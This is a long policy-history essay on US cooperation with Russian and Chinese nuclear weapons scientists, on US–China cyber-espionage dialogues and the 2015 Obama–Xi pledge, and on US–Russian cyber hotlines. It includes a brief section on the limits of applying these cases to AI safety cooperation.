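When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its nuclear complex ran short of money and morale. American officials worried that weapons, bomb material or experts might leave the country. Congress funded the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after the two senators behind it, to help keep them secure. Los Alamos, which had designed the first atomic bombs, and two other American weapons laboratories worked directly with their Russian counterparts.

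*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) compares this programme with the later Chinese one. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and first visited the two main Russian weapons institutes in 1992. Much of the work in Russia concerned the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material: fences, alarms and guards; rules about who may handle the material; and measurements and records that let staff notice if some goes missing.

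The scientists also did basic physics together, including fusion research that used explosives to generate pulses of electrical power. Hecker thinks basic science is the best place to start, because people who have worked on a harmless problem together find it easier to discuss a sensitive one. It also helped that the two sides were roughly equal. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so each expected to learn something from the other.

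The programme lasted about two decades. Most of it ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and relations broke down. Hecker credits American aid with helping Russia avoid "a nuclear security nightmare", but he ran part of the effort, and nobody can count the thefts it prevented. The programme did leave Russia with equipment and records that inspectors could check and that don't depend on the loyalty of unpaid guards.

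### The Chinese exchange

American contacts with Chinese weapons scientists began in 1978, when a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos. One member, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, had close but little-known ties to China's weapons programme. He spent the next sixteen years arranging visits in both directions.

In 1982 Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples, which Los Alamos wanted for the same reason that seismologists wanted to know the Soviet site. His hosts asked for help with PALs. When Agnew passed on the request, officials at the US Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was debatable, because the treaty mainly forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and China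 had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was short-sighted. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with PALs from Russia.

Both sides also used the visits to study each other's weapons programmes. Five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites in 1990. Three had links to foreign intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. In 1994, Chinese visitors asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Department of Energy refused.

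Hecker went to China twice that year, mainly because he worried about the security of its nuclear material. At a civilian institute in Beijing he found "lax or non-existent" safety and security practices. He and his colleagues also concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked one-point safety, a feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the high explosive at any single point.

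Scientists at the Chinese weapons academy in Mianyang wanted a broad programme that included safeguards, lasers, shock waves and computational physics. Hecker recommended starting with basic research and a few other areas, including weapons safety. The State Department approved an exchange in July 1994 but limited it to non-proliferation and safeguards. A group with representatives from six government bodies supervised every contact, in what Hecker calls a "stifling" bureaucracy.

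His own account suggests the officials had reason to be careful. Chinese scientists told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They conducted one on 7 October 1994, during the week of his visit, without his knowledge. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, has since reported that this test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. But a test in July 1996 did bring a safety improvement, an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. An American who helped make the weapons safer could easily have helped China develop more advanced warheads too.

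The exchange was modest. Steering groups from the two countries began meeting in 1995, workshops followed in 1996, and joint projects began in 1997. The work covered protecting nuclear material, verifying agreements, cooperative monitoring, export control, and energy and the environment. The main event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing. It was meant to show Chinese officials and managers how separate technologies could work as one system. For example, a radiation detector at a door is more useful if guards can check its alarm against an up-to-date record of what the room should contain.

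### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee also began to examine suspected spying at the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China held classified details of American warheads, including the submarine-launched W-88. The committee's report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

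In March the *New York Times* reported that the FBI suspected a scientist at Los Alamos. Two days later, the government announced that it had fired him, and officials named him as Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and received an apology from the judge. The newspaper later admitted shortcomings in its coverage.

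Specialists disputed much of the report. A group at Stanford University found that it got some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah accepted that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and thought this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones.

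Hecker also reads the Jeremiah panel as advising against abandoning scientific contacts. By his own summary, however, the panel only noted the contacts' potential value and asked for a separate assessment of them. The joint workshops could not have been the source of the informant's documents, because they began a year after he came forward, but earlier visits are harder to rule out.

The exchange stopped anyway. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

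By late 2003 relations between the two governments had improved, and Hecker tried to restart the exchange. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told him in January 2004 that he was in favour. But General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of developing and making China's nuclear weapons, wanted a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

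Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, also wanted to resume the exchanges with China. He could get the Bush administration to agree to call the earlier exchanges "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, he told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

Hu explained that Qian would not give way because he needed the letter, partly to repair his own reputation and that of his colleagues. The Chinese public had known little about the country's weapons programme, and many people now believed that its celebrated scientists had relied on stolen designs. Even friends and relatives seemed to believe it. The Obama administration did not write the letter either, and the weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange.

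Russian and Chinese weapons institutes had started working together by 1993, mostly on science relevant to weapons and much less on security. They were still in touch in June 2020, when the Chinese academy sent medical supplies to Russia's nuclear cities. China's weapons scientists therefore still had foreign contacts after the American exchange ended, but the United States lost one of its few sources of information about their work.

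### The civilian route and the Beijing centre

Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes recovered much better. American laboratories held another demonstration in Beijing in 2005. Before the 2008 Olympics, they helped Chinese agencies improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and remove thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. The two countries also worked on converting small Chinese-designed research reactors from highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, to low-enriched fuel.

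The largest project was a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing. The governments agreed to it in January 2011, and it opened in March 2016. It has laboratories and places to test security equipment, and it trains people from China and other countries in the region.

How much this improved security at China's weapons sites is uncertain. Hecker writes that the Americans don't know how much the defence complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it. He later says he believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, since the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institutes. That may well have happened, but his first statement better reflects what anyone outside China can know.

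Unofficial meetings filled part of the gap. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered topics such as security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Hecker had raised this subject with Chinese colleagues as early as 2004. They told him at first that it wasn't a problem in China, and it took several visits to change their minds. The later workshops taught methods for analysing possible attacks, and analysts from the institute that does theoretical work on Chinese warheads took part. Americans were therefore meeting some of the people they had lost contact with after the Cox Report.

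The Beijing centre is still open, but the two governments no longer use it together as they had planned. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI held a track two dialogue at the centre with two Chinese organisations. Thorpe writes in an NTI commentary that experts from the two countries still agree on plenty even though official communication is down. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research. Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

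### Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) why states sometimes share nuclear safety and security technology with a rival and sometimes withhold it. He argues that the decision depends largely on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple device by explaining the idea. Complex technology also requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists pass on by working together. Governments are wary of such work because it could expose weapon designs. Ding argues that they are more likely to allow it if their scientists have a history of cooperation.

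The two PAL cases support him. The Soviet Union was America's main enemy when McNaughton gave his speech, while China in 1982 was close to being a partner against Moscow, yet China did not receive more help than the Soviet Union. The Soviets had only heard a public description, which the Chinese could also read. The Chinese were asking for help with the technology itself, only four years after the first visit to Los Alamos.

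Russia in the 1990s also fits, since its weapons scientists had worked with Americans on the 1988 tests before they discussed the security of their own material. But a simpler explanation is that Russia needed money and Americans feared what might leak out of its laboratories. Hecker had expected similar turmoil in China but did not find it, so Washington had less reason to take risks there.

The Chinese exchange is the hardest case for Ding's argument. By 1998 the scientists had known each other for twenty years, and Los Alamos hoped to move from safeguards to weapons safety, much as Ding would predict. Then a spying scandal in Congress stopped them. In 2004 leading scientists on both sides still wanted to work together, but they could not get two phrases into a letter. Cooperation between scientists may make governments more willing to share safety technology, but it can't protect an exchange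 from such a scandal. The causation may also run the other way, because scientists can only build a record of cooperation if their governments let them meet.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Several writers have applied these cases to AI. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call American–Soviet work on verification instructive, though "not completely analogous". They suggest that the United States and China could exchange methods for red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) in areas such as biological weapons.

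The nuclear experts had an easier task than AI testers do, because they were measuring kilotons and the treaty had already set a limit of 150. AI testers have no agreed unit for how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. There is also no instrument like CORRTEX that could show whether a government is keeping to the 2024 US–Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons laboratories and AI developers also differ in ownership. The US government could decide in 1994 which subjects its weapons laboratories would discuss with China, because they worked for the Department of Energy. The private companies that build frontier models may treat their safety methods as trade secrets, and a Chinese developer is a commercial competitor to them as well as a foreign one. But companies can publish safety research without a government approving an exchange first, much as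 McNaughton could reach Soviet engineers by speaking in public.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The cable method would have worked on a bomb from 1968 as well as on one from 1988, because rock responds to a shock wave in the same way. The three years between the Washington summit and the treaty's entry into force therefore mattered little. AI developers replace their models several times in three years, and a test that was hard for one model may be useless for measuring its successors.

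Finally, knowledge about safety can make an AI system more capable. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to an army or a company. Nuclear safety had this problem too, to some extent. Kennedy held back weapons from Europe until he had plans for locks, so the locks made it easier to spread warheads. Hecker also believes that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular American secrets than in how Americans ran a weapons laboratory, which careful control of classified documents would not have concealed. He believes China later rebuilt its own laboratory along similar lines.

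RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious conclusion from the PAL case. It recommends contact between experts now because later cooperation may depend on it, but warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also help China advance. It suggests that risk-management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical cooperation. Work on these subjects would reveal less, but the nuclear scientists made their clearest gains by working on equipment together, as when they lowered cables into each other's test sites to measure yields that diplomats had argued about for years.

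## US–China talks on cyber intrusions since 2013

The American and Chinese governments have run two official channels on hacking since 2013, although the Chinese government denies stealing trade secrets from foreign computers. The American and Soviet scientists who measured explosions in 1988 had no such dispute, because nobody denied setting them off. The first US–China channel, a working group, first met in 2013 and closed ten months later. The second, a series of talks between ministers, began in 2015 after Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal business secrets to help its companies. Chinese intrusions into Western companies fell steeply in those years, but the decline began more than a year before the promise.

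### The working group of 2013

American complaints about Chinese hacking became much more specific in 2013. In February, security researchers traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of China's military, the People's Liberation Army, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye. In May, the Pentagon for the first time publicly blamed the Chinese government and military for thousands of cyberattacks.

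US Secretary of State John Kerry had announced the working group in April, during a visit to China. It first met on 8 July in Washington, with senior civilian and military officials from both countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, and Eric Rosenbach of the Pentagon led the American side, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S., China Talk Cyber Theft at Strategic Dialogue* (2013). Dai Bing of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. At China's demand, the Americans agreed to treat economic theft separately from military operations and espionage.

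The United States had lost some of its leverage by then. Edward Snowden had begun leaking documents about American spying in May, and FireEye thinks the leaks made it harder for Washington to rebuke China. The meeting's most concrete result was an agreement to meet again by the end of the year.

Chinese officials may have been franker in private than in public. At a congressional hearing that July, James Lewis, a former US official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that in private "they aren't disavowing it anymore". Lewis expected direct talks to work because similar talks with China on the spread of weapons had worked. Experts from both countries had also taken part in United Nations talks in June, where China accepted that existing international law applies in cyberspace, a position it had previously opposed. But this did not oblige either government to give up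 any particular operation.

### The indictments of 2014

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges accusing five Chinese military officers of hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. These were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking, according to the department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*.

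China suspended the working group the same day. Foreign ministry spokesman Qin Gang said that the Chinese military had never stolen trade secrets and that the United States spied on foreign leaders and companies. He blamed the suspension on an American "lack of sincerity", according to the ministry's *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014).

The 2014 dispute was over hacking, so the working group was the obvious place to discuss it, unlike the dispute over Taiwan that led China to break off the maritime talks in 2022. The 1980 naval review with the Soviets had been kept because it, too, was the place to discuss the dispute at hand. But the US Navy had sent its complaints privately to an attaché, whereas the 2014 indictment publicly named individual officers. The State Department and the Pentagon, which led the American side of the working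 group, also do not decide when prosecutors file charges.

Kerry went to Beijing that July. A senior White House adviser had been optimistic that China would return to the group, but the American officials "came home empty-handed", according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry’s Beijing trip* (2014).

### The promise of September 2015

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks. By September, newspapers were reporting that his administration was considering sanctions over Chinese economic espionage. On 16 September he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

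Diplomats also did some preparation. At the yearly high-level talks that summer, Kerry and the Chinese state councillor Yang Jiechi both called for a code of conduct in cyberspace, though the Council on Foreign Relations noted that neither gave details.

Xi visited Washington in late September. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two leaders agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The English text of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains exactly the same promise. Obama was wary when he announced the agreement. "The question now is, are words followed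 by actions?" he asked, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

### Why intent is hard to prove

The promise doesn't cover most spying. A government can still break into a foreign ministry to read its cables, or into a weapons manufacturer to learn about a rival's forces, as long as it doesn't intend to help its own companies compete. To show a violation, an accuser must establish who broke in, whether a government ordered or knowingly supported them, and why.

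Between August 2015 and March 2016, hackers whom FireEye suspected of working from China broke into an American high-tech company and began collecting data about navigational software, which could be useful to a missile designer or a maker of consumer devices. The victim can see which files the intruders copied, but not who reads them afterwards. FireEye concluded that such cases are difficult to classify without knowing how the data is eventually used.

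Government support is also hard to establish. The groups that FireEye tracked included military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company doubted that the Chinese state directed them all to the same degree. Officials in Beijing could blame an intrusion on a contractor and deny knowing about it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was true.

A government with good evidence of an intrusion may not want to publish it. *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, by the American law firm Akin Gump, pointed out that doing so could compromise sensitive intelligence. The accused government can then dismiss the charge as unproven. The US–China agreement appointed no one to settle such disputes, and Kimmel calls it unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

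Akin Gump still thought the agreement useful because it committed Xi personally, which raised the stakes for China. This reasoning depends on Xi having something to lose by breaking his word. Sanctions were one possible consequence, and Obama made clear when he announced the deal that he was still prepared to impose them.

### The cybercrime dialogue

The leaders also created a dialogue on cybercrime, to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would lead the American side, and an official of ministerial rank the Chinese side. Most of its work concerned requests for help with hacking and other online crime. The procedure was meant to work like this:

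1. One government notices malicious activity coming from the other's territory and asks for help. The two sides agreed on guidelines for what such a request should contain and how promptly the other side should respond.
2. The other government investigates, collects electronic evidence or tries to stop the activity, within the limits of its own law.
3. It sends back updates on the investigation and its results.
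4. If the response runs into trouble, officials can take the matter up the hierarchy by hotline. Chen (2015), in *Consensus reached on cybercrime*, reported that the hotline would connect officials up to the level of minister.
5. At the next dialogue, the ministers review how quickly and how well each side has answered.

Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson met the Chinese state councillor Guo Shengkun in Washington on 1 December 2015. Their experts on incidents and network protection were due to meet two days later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). The ministers also ordered a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through invented incidents, to teach each side what the other's agencies are allowed to do and how they do it.

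The exercise took place in April 2016, and both governments called it "informative and effective" at their second dialogue, in Beijing that June. Johnson did not attend because of a mass shooting in Orlando, and his under-secretary, Suzanne Spaulding, took his place (The Diplomat, 2016). The meeting produced a work plan for the hotline, with a test due before September. The ministers also scheduled an expert seminar on network security for August and asked for an action plan against business email scams, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016).

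By the third dialogue, in Washington on 7 December 2016, the two sides had opened the hotline and held the expert seminar, along with another on terrorists' use of technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), they now planned to exchange malware samples and the internet addresses that attackers used, to tell each other whether the information had been useful, and to help each other promptly with incidents that affected critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Guo said the dialogue had brought tangible results, according to CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016).

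Outsiders cannot easily check the results. The two sides kept a status report on their shared cases, but their three joint summaries don't give the number of requests either side made or answered. The third summary records a wish to "continue to use the hotline" but mentions no calls. It also recommends holding the dialogue once a year, instead of twice as the leaders had promised, with the next in 2017.

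### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best evidence on whether Chinese hacking changed comes from FireEye's June 2016 study. Its analysts reviewed 72 groups they suspected of operating in China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests. They drew on the company's breach investigations, monitoring service and other threat data, and counted a compromise when hackers remotely entered a victim's network.

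FireEye judged that a group was based in China by combining clues such as the language settings in its software, its working hours, its server locations and its choice of victims. The analysts acknowledged that they never have conclusive proof and that a careful group could plant some of these clues.

Of the 262 compromises identified, 182 were on American networks and 80 were elsewhere. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

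FireEye's chart shows *active* compromises, so an intrusion that lasted half a year presumably counts in each of those months. If so, the monthly figure is the number of networks the hackers were inside, not the number they newly entered. That would explain how some months could have more than 70 compromises when the total over more than three years was only 262.

The chart probably undercounts break-ins in its last few months, because victims often take a long time to find an intruder. In one of FireEye's cases, a group that entered an American software company in 2012 came back in 2014 and again in 2016. Some break-ins from early 2016 may well have been discovered after the study appeared. Late discovery is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since the fall started two years earlier.

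FireEye could observe only some intrusions, and which ones depended on who its customers were. But it had little reason to exaggerate the decline, because the decline was bad for its business. The company later cut jobs and lowered its 2016 revenue forecast from $780–810 million to $716–728 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

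American officials broadly agreed that hacking had fallen but were slower to attribute the decline to China's promise. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reported that intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's view that the change was part of an effort by Xi. Private security executives and government advisers told Reuters (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016) that China appeared to be keeping its promise. In another Reuters report, published by NDTV, a senior administration official did not draw that conclusion and said the government was still assessing the matter.

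### What caused the fall

The decline began in mid-2014, before Xi's promise, so the promise cannot have started it, though it could have deepened or prolonged it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment during the summit. If so, someone in Beijing could restrain at least some of the hackers, which made a promise from Xi worth having.

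American pressure fits the timing of the decline in hacking better. The five officers were charged in May 2014, just before the decline, so the charges that shut down the working group may have done more to reduce hacking than the group did. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline but could have sustained it in 2015. Kevin Mandia of FireEye counted that threat among several causes that "all contributed to a positive result".

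A third explanation is that Xi was reorganising the Chinese military for his own reasons. From 2012 he cracked down on people in the government and military who used state resources for their own agendas, possibly including officers who hacked companies for money on the side. He also brought cyber operations under tighter central control, but he did not create the new military branch that took them over until the end of December 2015, when the decline was well advanced. His anti-corruption campaign fits the dates better, though it began well over a year before the decline.

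The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye described the threat in 2016 as smaller in volume but "more focused, calculated, and still successful". One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed a favourite one in 2014. But another kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools, and a third gave up on American targets and moved to Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods, which counts against the idea that Beijing ordered all the groups to be stealthier.

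The causes are hard to separate because several happened at once. Judging by the dates alone, the indictments are the most likely to have started the decline. The anti-corruption campaign may have contributed, and the promise at most reinforced the decline.

FireEye's study also doesn't show that the improvement lasted, since its data stop eight months after the promise. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived. Michael Bell, who runs a security firm, said in Computer Weekly's *UK and China reach out across cyber no-man's land* that it "produced results until it didn't". Neither says when the relapse happened or counts later thefts to compare with FireEye's figures, so their judgments are better evidence that the agreement failed than of when or why it did.

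### The Geneva meeting of 2024

By the 2020s, American officials were also worried about hackers who had broken into the computer networks of American ports, water utilities and airports. Security researchers call this campaign Volt Typhoon. Chinese officials usually blamed it on a criminal group.

In December 2024, in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, American and Chinese officials discussed the intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the Chinese delegation had linked them to growing American support for Taiwan. The newspaper, as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, described the key remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. The remarks startled the American officials, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting,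 China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

Some retellings presented the hint as a confession. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, for example, reported that the Chinese side had "confirmed" the attacks. The underlying evidence is one newspaper's account, from unnamed people, of how the American delegation interpreted an ambiguous remark. The account is plausible partly because Lewis had described similar private candour eleven years earlier.

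The remark also sounds more like a warning than an attempt to cooperate. If Chinese officials meant that support for Taiwan would put American ports and water supplies at risk, a face-to-face meeting let them say so without a public admission. The Americans could report the remark to the White House, but it did not help water companies find the intruders.

The 2015 promise did not cover this campaign, because breaking into a water utility to be able to disrupt it in a conflict is not theft for commercial gain. The two governments' December 2016 plan to help each other with incidents affecting critical infrastructure was more relevant, but eight years later they were discussing whether one of them had caused such incidents.

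### Contact in 2025 and 2026

Cyber intrusions returned to the official agenda in September 2026 as part of the talks on AI. Before that month's summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States planned to raise cyberattacks directed by AI, according to a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026). American officials also intended to propose that the two countries track such threats together, according to a Reuters report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US And China Reportedly Prepare For High-Stakes AI Safety Dialogue*. Both reports describe American plans before the summit and are not evidence that China agreed.

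The two teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations that month. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges in standard diplomatic terms that don't show whether they covered hacking. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the US team. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary had led the 2015 cybercrime dialogue, so the subject had moved from law enforcement officials to trade negotiators.

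The dispute over hacking accusations resumed within weeks. On 9 October, after the US Justice Department commented on alleged Chinese hacking, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of double standards. She also called for "equal-footed dialogue and consultation" on cybersecurity risks, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026). The ministry did not propose a date or an agenda, but its request for talks differed from its response to the Justice Department in 2014, when it closed a channel.

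Britain appears to be trying something similar to the old hotline. Computer Weekly relayed reports that British and Chinese officials had explored a security forum with a direct line for discussing cyber incidents. The officials reportedly expected it to reduce the danger of misunderstanding Chinese attacks, but not to end them. The British government declined to comment on whether such an initiative existed.

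### What the technical staff could do

The working group of 2013 closed within a year, while the dialogue of 2015, on much the same subject, produced request guidelines, an exercise, two seminars and a working hotline in its first twelve months of meetings. The leaders' promise is an obvious explanation for the difference. It gave ministers a timetable, and they gave their staff tasks to finish before the next meeting. For example, the ministers asked for hotline procedures in December 2015, approved them in June 2016 and welcomed the hotline's launch that December.

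The comparison is not quite fair to the working group, which had to deal with an indictment when the dialogue did not. The threat of sanctions had also given China a reason to show progress by 2015. The dialogue is known to have kept up this pace only while Obama was in office, so its record doesn't show how well technical work would survive a change of president or a serious quarrel between the leaders.

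Military officials took part in the working group, but the published participant lists for the December 2015 dialogue included neither the People's Liberation Army nor the US Defense Department. The Chinese list included the police, the state security ministry and the internet regulator.

Police and network specialists were well suited to handling fraud, online child abuse and illegal gun sales, because neither government wanted to protect the criminals. The two sides' specialists could agree on what a request should include and send each other malware to analyse. But the officers the United States had charged belonged to the Chinese military, and Chinese police had no authority over its operations. Xi had that authority as head of the armed forces, but his promise gave the technical staff no way to check how he used it.

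## US–Russian cyber channels, 2013 to 2022

In 2013, the United States and Russia set up three communication links to keep a misunderstood computer intrusion from becoming a crisis. Neither side promised to give up any kind of hacking, whereas China promised two years later not to steal American business secrets. In October 2016, the United States used one of the links to warn Russia about interference in the American presidential election, and Russia denied responsibility. A separate expert group on ransomware had more success in 2021 and 2022, when it contributed to 14 arrests in Russia, but the White House left the group soon after Russia invaded Ukraine.

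### The three links of 2013

Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the links on 17 June 2013, at a G8 summit in Northern Ireland. The two sides had to negotiate even the name of the subject. Americans usually spoke of cybersecurity, meaning the safety of systems, networks and data, while Russians preferred "international information security", which also covers what people publish online. According to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), a chapter from the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, they settled on threats "to or in the use of" information technology, with the Americans supplying "to" and the Russians adding the rest.

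The first link connected the two countries' computer emergency teams, the offices that warn network operators about attacks. The second used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged arms-control messages. The third was a secure telephone line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, the body that coordinates security policy for the president.

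The nuclear centres were by far the oldest part of this system. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, the former navy secretary who had signed the 1972 naval agreement, campaigned for them in the early 1980s. They wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents of nuclear terrorism. The 1987 agreement gave the centres the narrower job of sending the notifications that other treaties require. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that Soviet negotiators had insisted on keeping the work strictly nuclear.

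The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. American staff work around the clock, translating each message as it arrives and passing it to the relevant agencies. Staff at both centres also test the line every two hours. The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in the first year, and later more than 25,000 under the New START treaty on nuclear arms. This routine makes it much less likely that a call will go unanswered, as Lloyd Austin's call to Beijing did in 2023.

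The link can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert, and the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the nuclear centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with 1995, when Norway told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket but the warning never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar detected the launch, and Boris Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a message through the Russian centre would have prevented the alert, which seems likely because the centre is inside the defence ministry.

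### The route of a query

Suppose an American power company finds malware that appears to come from Russia. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, a fact sheet from June 2013, and later accounts of the nuclear link suggest this route:

1. The American computer emergency team sends its Russian counterpart the technical details, such as a sample of the malware, so that both can help defenders block it. This exchange is routine and accuses nobody.
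2. If Washington considers the incident a national concern, officials write a formal inquiry and hand it to the nuclear centre. The link carries e-mail and attachments, so they can include technical files.
3. Duty staff in Moscow receive the inquiry, translate it and forward it to an agency that can investigate. In 2016 this was the computer-incident centre of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.
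4. The agency examines the data, and its answer goes back to Washington.
5. If the incident threatens to become a crisis, the two senior officials speak by telephone. Their line is part of the hotline between the leaders, so they can bring in the presidents quickly.

The fact sheet doesn't set a deadline for answering an inquiry or list the evidence an inquiry should contain. A working group could have filled such gaps. It first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*, and planned to meet twice a year. The second meeting never took place because the Obama administration froze the whole commission over the conflict in Ukraine. Officials could still send inquiries, but they no longer had a regular meeting like the navies' yearly review.

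### The message of October 2016

By autumn 2016 the US government had publicly accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee and leaking what it found. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted at least five direct warnings to Moscow before the election. Obama confronted Putin in person on 5 September. On 7 October Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin that threatened serious economic consequences.

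The United States sent its last warning over the link between the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres, which neither government had used for a cyber incident before. American and Russian officials both say it was sent on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. The message referred to the public accusation against Russia and to the scanning of state election systems. NBC Philadelphia quoted one sentence from it: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace."

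American officials disagreed about how good the message was. A senior intelligence official told NBC News, in a passage quoted by the blog Emptywheel, that it was "muddled" and gave no clear warning of consequences. Rice had the more modest aim of answering, without escalating, Russian officials' frequent objection that Washington did not use official channels. She thought Obama had already delivered the real warning in September.

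The Senate committee knew of eight messages in this exchange, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The Americans followed their first message with more technical information about the intrusions. The Russians denied any connection with the activity and said some of it had hit them too.

Nikolai Murashov, a deputy head of the FSB's computer-incident centre, described the answer more favourably. He said his centre had analysed the American data and sent an "exhaustive answer" before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election Interference* (2018). He offered to publish the correspondence if Washington agreed. Until it is published, outsiders can't tell how exhaustive the answer was or whether it arrived before the 2016 election.

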